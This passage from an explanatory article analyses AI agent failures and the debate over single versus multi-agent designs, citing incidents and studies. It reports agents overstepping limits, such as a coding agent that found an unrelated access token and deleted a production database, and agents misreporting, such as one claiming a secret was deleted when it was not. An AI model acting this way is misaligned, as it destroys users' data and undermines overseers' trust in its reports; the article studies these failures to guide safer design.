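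OpenClaw already had something similar. The version that one research group ran that same month prompted the agent to save important information to files before compaction, and placed several instruction files in the context on every turn. Like a summary, the saving step fails if the model doesn't recognise that an instruction is important. After the deletions, according to Tom's Hardware, the agent edited MEMORY.md, a memory file whose contents survive compaction. The agent can edit both this file and its own operating instructions, so it can still change or remove a rule stored in either.

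An agent can also break a rule that is in its context, as the 13 deletions after a fresh reminder show. *PIVOT* (2026) traced wrong answers back through agents' steps to the earliest decision that could have changed the result, and found that agents more often ignored information than lacked it. A list of rules also does not change the rest of the summary. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) compared an agent's next actions from the same point in a task, with the full history and with a summary. With the summary, the agent was less influenced by recent results that should have changed its course, and less reliable at recognising what it had finished and whether to stop.

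### Files moved into a missing folder

In July 2025 Anuraag Gupta, a product manager, asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move the files from some coding experiments into a new folder. He then couldn't find the folder, and Slashdot reports that after several searches the agent told him it had lost his data. Gupta, posting as anuraag2601, quoted the agent's explanation in *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*: the command to create the folder had "likely failed silently", and the agent had treated the later move commands as successful, though they had sent the files to an unknown location.

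Gupta reconstructs the events differently. A move command puts a file into the destination folder if that folder exists. If nothing by that name exists, the command can rename the file to that name instead. Each later move then gives another file the same name, replacing the previous one, until only the last file is left. On this account, the missing files no longer exist, rather than being in an unknown location. A commenter in the forum thread *Another AI fail. Letting AI write code and modify your file system* also objected that the agent's explanation made no sense.

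In both versions, the agent kept moving files into a folder that did not exist. The failed command behind this is less certain, hence the word "likely". The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI, links to what Gupta presented as the full record of the session. Such a record can show which commands ran and what they returned. The agent's explanation deserves less weight because the model wrote it afterwards.

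An agent's only information about the disk is what its tools return. If the output does not mention a failure, or the model misreads it, the history implies that the folder exists. Every later move then fits the agent's history but not the disk. The moves may not return a warning either, since moving a file to a missing folder can simply rename the file, which is a legal operation.

The remedy is to read the state back after each action. Listing the new folder before moving anything would have taken one more command and shown that the folder was missing. The check must also distinguish a folder from a file. If the agent had moved one file and then checked only whether something with the folder's name existed, the check would have passed, because the renamed file now had that name. Reading back also can't recover an overwritten file, so it is safer to copy the files, compare the copies with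 the originals and only then delete the originals.

Access restrictions can interfere with checking. Gupta's agent thought his files might be outside the project folder, but it told him that its security settings prevented it from searching there.

### Reports that contradicted the system

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (February 2026), tested OpenClaw agents, four running on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents ran on isolated virtual machines and had email, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Over two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to break them. The paper describes 11 representative cases. In several of them, an agent reported success when the state of the system showed otherwise.

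One researcher told an agent called Ash a fictional password by email, asked it to keep the secret and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email. It eventually proposed resetting its whole email setup, and the researcher agreed. Ash then reported that the reset was complete and the secret deleted. Ash's owner looked at the mailbox on the provider's website and found the message still there, because the reset had removed only the email program's local setup. The reset had also cut off Ash's access to the mailbox, so Ash could no longer check whether the message was gone.

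In another case, a researcher asked Ash to keep a timestamp in a file and watch the file for changes. Ash started two background programs, accurately reported that the setup was complete and moved on, without mentioning that the programs would run forever. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly listed wasted resources and processes that would be hard to stop, yet left the two existing programs running.

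In a simpler case, the owners told an agent to check its email and reply where appropriate, and it answered the same messages again and again. They first tried asking it to keep a record of its replies. Eventually they told it to answer only unread messages, so that the mailbox recorded which ones it had handled. This often works better than asking an agent to remember, provided nothing else marks messages as read.

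Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, not measuring how often agents fail, and their setup went against OpenClaw's advice not to let several people give one agent instructions. The cases show that capable models can make false reports in a realistic setting, but not how often they would do so for an ordinary user.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS sells software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. On 24 April 2026 its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing. Jer Crane describes what followed in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. It looked for an access token, which works like a password for programs, and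 found one in a file unrelated to the task. With one command that took nine seconds, it deleted the volume that held the live database, along with the backups stored on it.

Crane, the company's founder, then asked the agent why. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, without checking or reading Railway's documentation. It also quoted a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked. Git tracks versions of code, so the rule did not literally cover a request to Railway, although its purpose plainly applied.

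Some parts of the reply, which Crane calls a confession, are better supported than others. Railway's account confirms the command and the deletion, and the session record could show whether the agent opened the documentation. The model's statement that it guessed about staging is an explanation of why it chose the action, written in answer to an accusing question. It would be stronger evidence if the same assumption appeared in the agent's reasoning before the deletion.

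The model made at least three poor choices. It deleted a volume instead of asking, searched for a token, and used one that Crane had created for managing web domains. The damage those choices could do depended on the access rights. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to everything in the account. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made on Railway's website before it took effect, but the programming interface the agent used deleted data at once.

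Crane and Railway disagree about who was responsible for the token. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens could not be limited and that nothing had warned him how much this one could do. Abdelwahab answered that Railway offered tokens limited to one project or one environment, but conceded that this choice was not obvious when creating a token. Railway recovered the database and extended the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API.

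Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, separated rules from access in an experiment. They define the unsafe actions in a state s as

A_unsafe(s) = A_exec(s) \ A_auth(s)

or everything the agent can execute minus everything its operator has authorised. They ran five models through simulated office and engineering tasks, such as sorting mail and moving a dataset. In some runs they left the operator's rules out of the agent's summary, and in some they made an unauthorised action available. A permitted way of doing the task was always open. Each figure below is the share of 300 runs in which the agent carried out an unauthorised action.

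| | No unauthorised action available | Unauthorised action available |
|---|---|---|
| Rules in context | 0% | 9% |
| Rules left out | 0% | 55% |

The first column is all zeros by design, because an agent can't take an action that doesn't exist. That is the practical case for narrow permissions, which work whatever the model outputs. The 9% shows that rules in the context prevented many violations but not all, and by Crane's account PocketOS belongs in that cell. On ten further tasks, Ying and colleagues saw no violations in 250 runs with the rules in place and violations in 62% of runs without them. On the four of those tasks where violations had been most common, there were none when a summary kept the rules, and violations in 87% of runs when it left them out. The researchers removed the rules on purpose, so these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary compaction would cause harm.

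A token limited to staging would have made the PocketOS command fail on the live volume. But narrow permissions protect fully only if they apply to every credential the agent can reach, and this agent found a token that nobody had given it for the task. They also help less when the task requires the same permission that can cause the damage. Yue's agent would eventually need permission to delete emails, and Gupta's had to move files.

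For tasks like these, the program can hold each destructive action until the user approves it or, as Railway now does, make deletions reversible for a time. Crane wants confirmations that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as a text message to the owner. This would give the user single authority in practice. Yue and Crane had the right to overrule their agents, but neither system required the agent to wait for their approval.

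### Sorting failures by module

Several studies sort a single agent's failures by where they arise. *AgentDebug* uses five groups (memory, reflection, planning, action and the surrounding system) and emphasises that one early error can spread through later steps. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) ran 34 tasks with two models and three agent frameworks, 204 runs in all, and recorded 104 failures. It divided these into failures in planning, carrying out the plan and producing the response, and identified 19 causes.

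*Aegis* (2025) studied how agents interact with their environment, using 142 failed traces (3,656 turns in total) from three models and five kinds of work. It classifies each trace by the first subtask that failed and ignores slips that the agent corrected. In Gupta's case, if the folder command did fail, the first failure would be creating the folder, although the files were lost only in the moves that followed. A repair aimed at that first failure would make folder creation more reliable, but checking the destination before each move would also protect against folders that go missing for other reasons.

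Some of these taxonomies have a category for an agent that contradicts itself. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) lists "action mismatch", where an agent's action contradicts its own reasoning. A similar mismatch made up 13.2% of labels in the Berkeley study. *Diagnosing with Insights* separates action mismatch from "insufficient context", where essential information never reached the model. The distinction helps in choosing a remedy, because a protected list of rules would help with missing information but not with a model that reasons correctly and then acts otherwise.

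Labels based on traces can't show why a model contradicts the information it was given. Aghzal and colleagues examined the internals of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, as it used live websites. At each step the program gave the model a list of actions available on the page, and in 32.6% of 2,071 steps the model chose an action that was not on the list. Typically it tried to use a search box that the page did not have, apparently because it had settled on searching as its strategy.

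The researchers trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity just before it began to write. Given one valid and one invalid step, the classifier ranked the invalid one as riskier about 80% of the time. Shifting the model's activity along the direction the classifier found corrected 85% of the invalid choices but made 7% of the valid ones invalid. Much of the benefit disappeared after a small change in how the prompt listed the actions. A program that rejects any action missing from the list would catch all these errors without looking inside the model, but the model would still have to find a strategy that the page allowed.

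## Dividing one product among subagents: the dispute between Cognition and Anthropic

When a job may not fit in one agent's context, developers can divide it among subagents that each start with a fresh context. In June 2025 two companies gave seemingly opposite advice about doing this. Walden Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published an essay called "Don't Build Multi-Agents". A day later, as ZenML's *Multi-Agent Systems in Production* (2026) recounts, Anthropic described a research product in which a lead agent directs several subagents. Much of the disagreement, though not all, arises because Yan was thinking mainly of agents that write one program together, while Anthropic's subagents search for information.

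### The background and the bird

Yan's example is a copy of Flappy Bird, a phone game in which the player steers a bird through gaps between green pipes. A main agent asks one subagent for the background, including the pipes and their hitboxes (the areas where contact counts as a collision), and asks another for the bird. Each subagent knows only what the main agent tells it. jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems* (2025) reports a version from a session with Yan in which the background looks like a Mario game and the bird seems to belong to a different game.

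If both subagents get the user's full request and everything the main agent has read and done, the Mario scenery should disappear, but the parts may still not fit together. The request probably didn't specify how tall the bird is, how fast it falls or whether the drawing should be blocky or smooth. The background subagent has to choose the size of the gap between the pipes, which limits the size of the bird. If it leaves a gap of 100 pixels and the other subagent draws a bird 120 pixels tall, the game is unplayable even though both followed the request. Yan calls such choices implicit decisions. Almost any action involves some, and subagents working in parallel can't see each other's.

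Small chances of a mismatch add up. If two subagents face 20 unspecified choices and have an independent 95% chance of picking compatible answers on each, all 20 will be compatible about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Real choices aren't independent, and two copies of one model probably share many habits, which would make a full match more likely. But a real program involves far more than 20 choices.

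Cognition drew two principles from this. The first is to share full context, which *Cognition / Devin*, a set of notes on the essay, explains as passing on whole agent traces and not just individual messages. The second is that actions carry implicit decisions, so a system has to keep its components from making conflicting ones. The second principle makes the requirement to share context much stricter, because a copy of the history handed over at the start goes out of date once the subagents begin to act. In practice, it rules out parallel work on parts that have to fit together.

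In the resulting single-threaded design, one agent, or a series of agents that each see everything their predecessors did, works through the parts in order. The agent draws the pipes first, and when it comes to the bird it can look up the size of the gap. This is slower, and the context has to hold the whole job. Anthropic's *Harness design long running apps* reports that models tend to lose coherence on long tasks as the context window fills. Cognition addressed this problem by training a separate model to pick out the parts of the history that later steps need, though Yan warned that other companies might not find the effort worthwhile. Such a model can also omit something important, as the summary of Yue's session apparently omitted her instruction to wait.

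Even a single writer needs context. Some code editors, including Cursor and Windsurf, have used a strong model to describe a change in words and a simpler model to edit the file. According to Yan, the botched edits that users complain about often happen because the strong model left a detail out of its description.

### Anthropic's research system

Anthropic's system answers questions that require a lot of searching. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic shares blueprint for Claude Research agent using multiple AI agents*, a lead agent analyses the question, plans an approach and starts several subagents. The subagents search different aspects of the question at the same time, each in its own context, and condense what they find for the lead agent. In a passage that Willison quotes, Anthropic describes search as essentially compression. Separate contexts suit it because a subagent can read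 a great deal and pass on very little. The lead agent combines the findings into one answer, and according to ByteByteGo's *How Anthropic Built a Multi-Agent Research System*, another agent handles the citations.

The searchers do not meet Cognition's first requirement, shared context. But the lead agent controls the research and alone writes the answer, so the system has a single authority and something close to a single writer. The agents do not all have to run on the same model. In the version Anthropic tested, the lead agent ran on Claude Opus 4 and the subagents on the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.

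Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* reports that this team outperformed a single agent running on Opus 4 by 90.2% on an internal evaluation. The gain was greatest for questions with many independent parts, such as naming all the board members of a group of technology companies. From the wording, the 90.2% appears to be a relative gain, which could mean a rise from 10 points to 19 or from 50 to 95. If so, and if the scale was 100 points, the single agent scored no more than about 53.

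The team also used far more tokens than the single agent. *Evaluating the hype insights on multi agent system* quotes Anthropic's figures that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many. If those averages hold for the evaluation, the team used nearly four times as many tokens as the single agent. ZenML's *Building production multi agent research systems with Claude* adds that token use explained 80% of the variance in performance. That figure describes variation across runs, which is different from the gap between the two designs, so it doesn't show that 80% of the gain came from using more tokens. Only a comparison at equal token use can show how much of the gain a single agent would have made, or several single agents each working on the whole question, with a vote at the end.

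Such a comparison would need some care, because a single agent can't simply use four times as many tokens. At some point its context fills up and it has to compact. The extra context that subagents provide is a real advantage of the design, even if its effect is hard to separate from that of the extra tokens. The difference in models is less of a concern, since the team searched with the smaller model, which probably hurt its results.

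Prompting is another uncontrolled factor. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* describes customers who spent months on elaborate teams of agents and then got equivalent results by improving a single agent's prompt. The 90.2% figure doesn't show how much work had gone into the prompt of the single agent in the evaluation. The figure also doesn't carry over to programming, because multi-agent systems, as ByteByteGo notes, are less effective when the parts of a task depend closely on one another.

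Anthropic later reported a much smaller gain. According to its *Agent Harness Design*, letting Claude Opus 4.6 start subagents improved results by 2.8% over the best single-agent runs on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The test and the models were different, so the figures don't show that the advantage of teams has shrunk from 90% to 3%. The best single-agent runs are also a harder baseline to beat, and a single agent that already does well leaves less room for improvement.

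### Reading is easier to merge than writing

LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, argued that the two essays were more compatible than they looked. Both treat managing context as the central problem, and according to the summary in Plushcap's *How and when to build multi agent systems*, reading is easier to do in parallel than writing. Yan similarly said that the designers of the coding agents Claude Code and OpenCode were careful to limit their subagents to reading, such as finding files or tracing where a program uses a library.

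The difference arises partly because a bad research result is easier to discard than a bad part of a program. Two research subagents can read the same page without changing it, and if one returns something useless, the lead agent can ignore it, wasting some tokens. In the Flappy Bird case, the lead agent needs both the bird and the pipes, so it has to redraw one to match the other, and other code may already depend on both. The research system also has one agent compose the answer, and that agent makes nearly all the implicit decisions involved in writing, such as which terms to use, what to put first, and how much detail to include.

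But reading also involves implicit decisions. Anthropic gives market trends in Asia and Europe as an example of research that subagents can do in parallel with no shared context. Suppose the question is how many electric buses the two regions bought. The subagent researching Asia includes Turkey and uses figures for 2024, while the one researching Europe also includes Turkey but uses figures for 2025. Each number may be correct, but if the lead agent adds them, it counts Turkey twice and mixes two years, and the final answer will read as smoothly as a correct one.

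The lead agent could spot this if both subagents named their countries and years, but a condensed message may omit them, as HyperAgent's did with the pylint fix. Even an obvious contradiction can be hard to settle, because, as jxnl.co points out, when read-only subagents return conflicting information, the main agent has to resolve it without the full context. It can start another search, which takes more computation but damages nothing. Duplicated work is usually just wasteful, but it can also mislead the lead agent. If two subagents find the same press release and neither cites it, the lead agent may mistake their reports for independent confirmation.

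The bus counts fail for the same reason as the bird and the pipes. In both cases, the two results had to match on points nobody had specified. Reading is safer because its results less often have to match so exactly and the lead agent can discard them. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) similarly suggests that large gains from multiple agents may be limited to subtasks that need little shared context, which would exclude some research and include some programming.

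### Cognition's revision

Yan returned to the subject on 22 April 2026 with "Multi-Agents: What's Actually Working". Cognition summarises the new position on its site: "a narrower class works, where agents contribute intelligence while writes stay single-threaded". The emphasis has moved from shared context to a single writer, and one of the arrangements Cognition now recommends contradicts its earlier principle of sharing everything.

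In that arrangement, Devin writes the code and a separate agent reviews it without seeing Devin's history. ZenML reports that the reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each pull request (a proposed set of changes to a program), and that about 58% of them are severe, such as logic errors or security holes. Cognition gives two main reasons for withholding the history. First, models make worse decisions as their contexts get longer, and after hours of work Devin's context is full of commands and abandoned attempts. The reviewer starts with only the changes and looks up whatever else it needs. Second, the reviewer can question a user's mistake, such as a request for an insecure design, which Devin may have accepted as an instruction.

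The reviewer works outside the shared context and sends its findings back to Devin, the single writer, which decides what to do about the bugs. Devin has the fuller context, including what the user asked for, and has to reject suggestions that would contradict the user or go beyond the task. Without this filtering, the two agents can also get stuck in a loop.

Cognition's figures show that the reviewer finds bugs Devin had missed, but not that its clean context is the reason. Testing this would require comparing it with a reviewer that had seen the history, or with Devin checking its own work again. The number of false alarms also matters, since each one gives Devin another chance to make a bad change.

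Cognition also tried letting a small, fast model, SWE-1.5, write the code and consult a larger one when it needed help. SWE-1.5 was not good enough at recognising when to ask, or at asking. The company got better results by passing the larger model a full copy of the context and encouraging broad questions, such as what to do next. If the writer had never opened an important file, the most useful answer was to tell it to read the file, but the larger model tended to theorise instead. The arrangement worked better between strong models. Cognition ran Claude and GPT together in its product and saw gains on difficult cases, because each was better at some kinds of work. A system with one writer can evidently benefit from a second model with different strengths and still work coherently.

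Cognition's third arrangement is harder to reconcile with its slogan. In March 2026, Cognition's *Devin Can Now Manage a Team of Devins* announced that a main Devin could divide a large task among others. Each works in parallel on its own virtual machine, where it can run commands and test its changes. The main Devin assigns the work, resolves conflicts and compiles the results. Several agents therefore write at once, each on its own copy. This is still single-threaded if the term means that each copy has one writer and that one agent controls what goes into the final product. Separate machines stop the Devins from overwriting each other's files, but their implicit decisions can still conflict, and the main Devin won't find out until it combines the work.

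By ZenML's account, Cognition found that making these teams behave coherently took more work than expected, and it was still improving them. Its unsolved questions included how a subagent could report a discovery that should change what the other subagents were doing. The Flappy Bird example has the same problem, because the subagent drawing the bird needs information about the gap while it is still drawing. Cognition dismissed the idea of letting agents negotiate with each other in an unstructured network and relied on the manager, a form of single authority.

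Yan's explanation in 2025 was that collaboration takes considerable intelligence. An engineer working with a colleague keeps track of what the colleague knows, doesn't understand and needs to hear, and Yan thought models at the time did this poorly. He expected the skill to develop as single agents improved. By 2026 Cognition planned to train its own models to communicate with other agents. This was consistent with Epoch AI's 2025 forecast that training would replace systems held together mainly by elaborate prompts.

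### Anthropic's advice on when to divide the work

Anthropic's guidance to developers is now closer to Cognition's than the 90.2% figure might suggest. *Building multi-agent systems* tells them to start with a single agent, and estimates that a team of agents uses 3 to 10 times as many tokens for an equivalent task. It says a team tends to do better when irrelevant material is crowding the context, when parts of the task can run in parallel, or when the work calls for specialised tools or instructions. To keep the context uncrowded when a customer service agent needs an old order to diagnose a fault, for example, a subagent can read more than 2,000 tokens of order history and return the 50 to 100 that matter. For research, Anthropic says parallel work improves thoroughness more than speed, because the total amount of computation often makes a team slower overall.

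The guide recommends dividing work according to the context it requires. An agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes how the feature is supposed to work. In one experiment, Anthropic gave planning, implementation, testing and review to separate subagents, and they spent more tokens on coordination than on the work itself. Like Yan, Anthropic compares the repeated handoffs to a game of telephone.

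According to the guide, two agents can safely build different components if the components have a well-defined interface. For Flappy Bird, someone would have to specify the bird's height, the gap size and the drawing style in writing before either subagent starts. The specification makes implicit decisions explicit, but only those its author thinks of. If the bird subagent finds halfway through that the bird has to be taller, the specification is wrong, and somebody has to tell the other subagent. Yan also regards planning as a way to manage context, because committing to a structure early leaves less to pass on later.

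Anthropic expects the case for subagents to weaken in some areas as models improve. It recommends a separate subagent for verification, which needs only the finished work and the criteria for success, but adds that lead agents running on models such as Claude Opus 4.5 can increasingly check their subagents' work themselves. A separate verifier typically fails by running one or two tests and declaring that everything passes. Better compaction lets one agent work for longer, and a tool that looks up other tools when the agent needs them can cut tool-related tokens by up to 85%. Both remove reasons to divide a job, so the work returns to the main agent.

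A second guide, Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, is more encouraging, and suggests subagents for any task that involves exploring ten or more files or has at least three independent pieces. It advises against them for small jobs, for steps that depend on each other and for edits to the same file. These subagents can't communicate with one another, so work that requires coordination between them needs a different and more expensive arrangement.

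The two guides disagree about pipelines. *Building multi-agent systems* advises against dividing the planning, implementation and testing of one feature between agents, because these stages share too much context. The Claude Code guide recommends separate subagents for design, implementation and testing, provided the handoffs are clear, but says a single session is usually cleaner when each step needs the full output of the last. Both guides are based on Anthropic's experience with its own products and customers, and neither includes a measurement that would settle the disagreement.

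The two guides disagree partly about whether a tester should know why the programmer made each choice. One treats not knowing as a loss, and the other treats it as a fresh perspective. Both effects appear in Cognition's review loop, where a reviewer that doesn't know the reasons behind the code is more likely to question it but, for the same reason, is a poor judge of which changes the user would accept.

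## One agent against several under equal conditions

Cognition and Anthropic both argued from experience with their own products. Settling the matter would require giving one agent and several agents the same tasks, tools, prompts and budget. Kim and colleagues, at Google and MIT, tried this on a large scale. Their December 2025 paper covered 180 configurations, each of them one model in one arrangement of agents on one benchmark, and a later revision covers 260. The study mostly concerns shared context, because a single agent can see everything it has done, while the members of a team can't see everything the others have done. It is also relevant to single authority, because only some of the teams have an orchestrator. A smaller experiment varies whether all the agents run on the same model.

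### The five arrangements

The single agent works in one loop with one history, so each step can draw on all the earlier ones. In the independent arrangement, three agents work in parallel without exchanging messages, and a final step joins their outputs end to end. A centralized team has an orchestrator that gives work to three subagents, reads what they return and can send them out again, for up to five rounds. The subagents don't message one another, so one subagent's findings reach the others only if the orchestrator passes them on. A decentralized team has no orchestrator. Its three agents work, read each other's messages and revise for three rounds, then settle on an answer by consensus. The hybrid keeps the orchestrator and adds some direct messages between subagents.

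The original study used four benchmarks and nine models, ranging from GPT-5 nano, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet up to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Finance Agent has questions like those a junior analyst might get, PlanCraft has crafting tasks from Minecraft, WorkBench has office tasks such as email and scheduling, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions whose answers are scattered across several websites. The revision added SWE-bench Verified, which has real software bugs, and Terminal-Bench, which has command-line tasks.

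The table gives the single agent's average score on the original four, then each team's change relative to it.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | 0.349 | +57% | +80.8% | +74.5% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.318 | −35% | +0.2% | +9.2% |
| WorkBench | 0.629 | −11% | −1.2% | +5.7% |
| PlanCraft | 0.568 | −70.0% | −50.4% | −41.4% |

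Hybrid teams gained 73.2% on Finance Agent and lost 39.0% on PlanCraft. These are relative changes, so the 80.8% gain is a rise of 28 percentage points, from 0.349 to 0.631, and the 70.0% loss is a fall of 40 points, from 0.568 to 0.170.

### Why finance gained and crafting lost

A finance question can often be split into independent parts. One agent can look at a company's revenue, another at its costs and a third at its competitors, without changing the figures the others read. In PlanCraft, every action changes the inventory that the next action has to start from.

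Suppose a player has five planks and wants a wooden pickaxe, which takes three planks and two sticks. Two planks make four sticks, so five planks are just enough. If two agents both read the inventory and each turns two planks into sticks, only one plank remains, too few for the pickaxe. A single agent would have seen after its first action that it had three planks and four sticks, and would have made the pickaxe.

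Kim and colleagues also attribute the losses to the agents' limited reasoning budget. Tracking a changing inventory uses most of it, and messages take up part of the rest. That may be true of the teams that communicate, but the independent agents sent no messages and lost the most, so messages can't fully explain the losses. Something about dividing the work or combining the results must have hurt performance too.

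The study also scores each benchmark for complexity, and Finance Agent (0.407) and PlanCraft (0.419) score almost the same. Kim and colleagues conclude that the result depends on whether a task can be divided. This is plausible, but they have no separate measure of divisibility that could predict the result for a new task. The complexity score doesn't help much either, because it is calculated partly from how badly teams did on the benchmark.

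Having an orchestrator made little difference to overall success. Centralized teams averaged 0.463 and decentralized teams 0.477, about the same as the single agent's 0.466. The orchestrator had more effect on the kinds of errors that appeared. The rate of logical contradictions, where an agent asserts something and its opposite, was 9.1% in centralized teams and 11.5% in decentralized ones, against a baseline of 12.3% to 18.7%. Omissions of earlier facts fell to 8.3% in centralized teams, from a baseline of 15.8% to 25.2%. So a reviewing orchestrator seems to catch some incoherence.

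Teams also make errors that a single agent can't, such as misreading a message or assigning the same work twice. The rate of these errors was 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% in decentralized ones and 12.4% in hybrids, whose subagents receive messages from both the orchestrator and each other. The rate was zero in independent teams because their agents don't exchange messages, but their outputs could still contradict each other, which this measure doesn't count.

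### Two measures of error amplification

The study's most quoted numbers are its error amplification figures, 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized ones. Kim and colleagues gave these figures in a January 2026 post for Google, under the heading "Architecture as a safety feature", and described error amplification as the rate at which one agent's mistake propagates to the final result. Readers can easily misread the first figure as meaning that a team of independent agents fails 17 times as often as one agent. The first version of the paper encouraged this by defining error amplification as a ratio of failure probabilities.

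The revision separates two measures. The task-level measure is that ratio of failure probabilities. If P is the share of tasks that a system gets right, then

A_task = (1 − P_team) / (1 − P_single)

Both 17.2 and 4.4 are values of the trace-level measure, which is estimated from the tokens in the agents' execution traces. The ratio of task error rates is much smaller, about 1.1 to 1.3.

The ratio of a team's failure rate to the single agent's can be calculated from the published scores. On PlanCraft, the single agent scored 0.568 and the centralized team 0.282, so the ratio is 0.718/0.432 = 1.66, or 66% more failures for the team. On Finance Agent, the single agent scored 0.349 and the centralized team 0.631, so the ratio is 0.369/0.651 = 0.57, or 43% fewer failures for the team. Averaged over the four original benchmarks, the ratio is about 1.06 for centralized teams and 1.24 for independent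 ones.

A task-level ratio of 17.2 would have been impossible here. The single agent failed 53.4% of the time on average, so even a team that failed at everything would have a ratio of only 1/0.534, or 1.87. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves a different limit. If n agents each handle one subtask, each goes wrong with probability p, and any single error spoils the result, then the team fails with probability

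1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ np

so the ratio can't exceed n, which is 3 for a team of three. The same paper nevertheless cites 17.2 and 4.4 as support for its theorem, on the ground that one is about 3.9 times the other and a central checker ought to reduce errors. Taken literally, and assuming errors are rare, a 3.9-fold reduction would require the orchestrator to catch roughly three quarters of them. The task scores give no sign of anything so effective.

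Kim and colleagues also report factual error rates, which differ less between arrangements than the trace-level numbers do. Teams whose members communicated made an average of 22.7% fewer factual errors than the single agent, while independent teams made 4.6% more. The trace-level numbers are at best a ranking of the arrangements by how far errors spread through what the agents wrote.

### How far the results reach

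The budgets were less equal than the paper's summary suggests. Kim and colleagues write that all systems had the same total of reasoning tokens, 4,800 per trial on average, but the single agent averaged 7.2 turns, the centralized team 27.7 and the hybrid 44.3. The listed settings allow 10 iterations for a single agent, 27 for three debaters (three each in each of three rounds), and up to 45 for three subagents under an orchestrator. The single agent and the centralized team also had almost the same success rate, but the single agent had about three times as many successes per token, so the two can't have used the same number of tokens. *PACE* (Sajjadi Mohammadabadi, 2026), an audit of nine studies of this kind, classes the budgets as approximately matched, by a cap on iterations.

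If the teams could do more work, that may explain some of their gain on Finance Agent. It would also make their losses on PlanCraft more striking, since they did worse even with the extra turns.

The independent design is also unusual because its final step only joined the agents' outputs. Developers who run several agents without letting them talk normally take a vote or pick the best answer, so the poor results are weak evidence of how well those systems work.

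The two later benchmarks used 20 tasks each because running them is expensive, so the margin of error on a typical score is about 20 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 70% of the SWE-bench tasks alone and 50% in a centralized team, but the 95% intervals (50 to 90% and 30 to 70%) overlap. A few differences are large enough to take seriously, such as GPT-5 nano's rise from 5% alone to 35% in a centralized team.

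Kim and colleagues fitted a formula that predicts a configuration's score from the model's ability, the number of tools and agents, the single agent's score, and measured features of each arrangement, such as its overhead. In the first version of their paper, which used four benchmarks, the formula explained 51% of the variance in scores it had not been fitted to. In the revision, which used six, it explained 37%, or 41% with a better measure of the models' ability. They first reported excellent predictions for a benchmark left out entirely, but in the revision they concede that absolute scores on an unseen benchmark are hard to predict. They also first reported that errors spread more when there are more tools, an effect with a coefficient of −0.097 that appeared reliable. In the revision, the coefficient is 0.022 and indistinguishable from zero.

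A more basic problem is that the data behind the formula can't show which features of an arrangement cause a team to do well or badly. The study covers only five arrangements and gives each a single value for error amplification, one for overhead and so on, which it applies to every benchmark. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) similarly objects that the model is empirical and not structural, and that it does not separate task size from architecture.

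The best-supported finding is that teams help less when the single agent already does well, with the break-even point at a single-agent score of about 45%. This finding passed the strictest of the paper's statistical checks. Part of the effect is arithmetic. A team can gain at most 10 points over an agent that scores 90%, and if luck raised the single agent's score, the team looks worse by comparison. The large gain and the large loss also come from benchmarks on opposite sides of the break-even point, and these benchmarks differ in much more than the single agent's score.

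The researchers also tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash on BrowseComp-Plus. The formula predicted that the hybrid arrangement would be best for all three, but in each case a centralized or decentralized team did better. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score only from 0.45 to 0.48, but raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 0.36 to 0.50 and Gemini 3 Flash's from 0.34 to 0.48. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so the sizes of the gains and losses may not hold for current models.

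A separate experiment on the same benchmark compared teams that mixed a stronger and a weaker model with teams that used the stronger one throughout. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower on average, while decentralized mixed teams scored 2.0 points higher. Within each company's models, teams did better when the weaker model directed the stronger one than the other way around. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet directing Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.42, and the reverse scored 0.37. Most of the mixed teams paired a strong model with a weak one from the same company, so they are a poor test of the arrangement Cognition liked, in which two strong models from different companies work together.

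### Why a handoff cannot add information

There is a theoretical reason to expect a single agent to win. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, derive it from the data processing inequality, a standard theorem of information theory. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything in a single agent's context, and M the messages that a team would write from C and pass on. The mutual information I(Y; X) measures how much knowing X reduces one's uncertainty about Y. The theorem says that

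I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Anyone who has C can write the message M, ignore the rest of C, and answer as the recipient of M would have. So if Pₑ(X) is the lowest error rate that any method could reach from X, then Pₑ(C) ≤ Pₑ(M). For example, no method could have recovered the pylint fix from the HyperAgent message that left it out.

The theorem is correct, but it compares the best possible use of C with the best possible use of M, and real models use long contexts imperfectly. They overlook things in the middle, and irrelevant material distracts them. Tran and Kiela allow for this by giving the single agent a degraded context, C̃. The theorem still guarantees that C̃ has no more information than C, but it doesn't establish whether C̃ or M has more. A team whose members each read a short, clean part of the material may therefore do better than one agent that has all of it and uses it badly.

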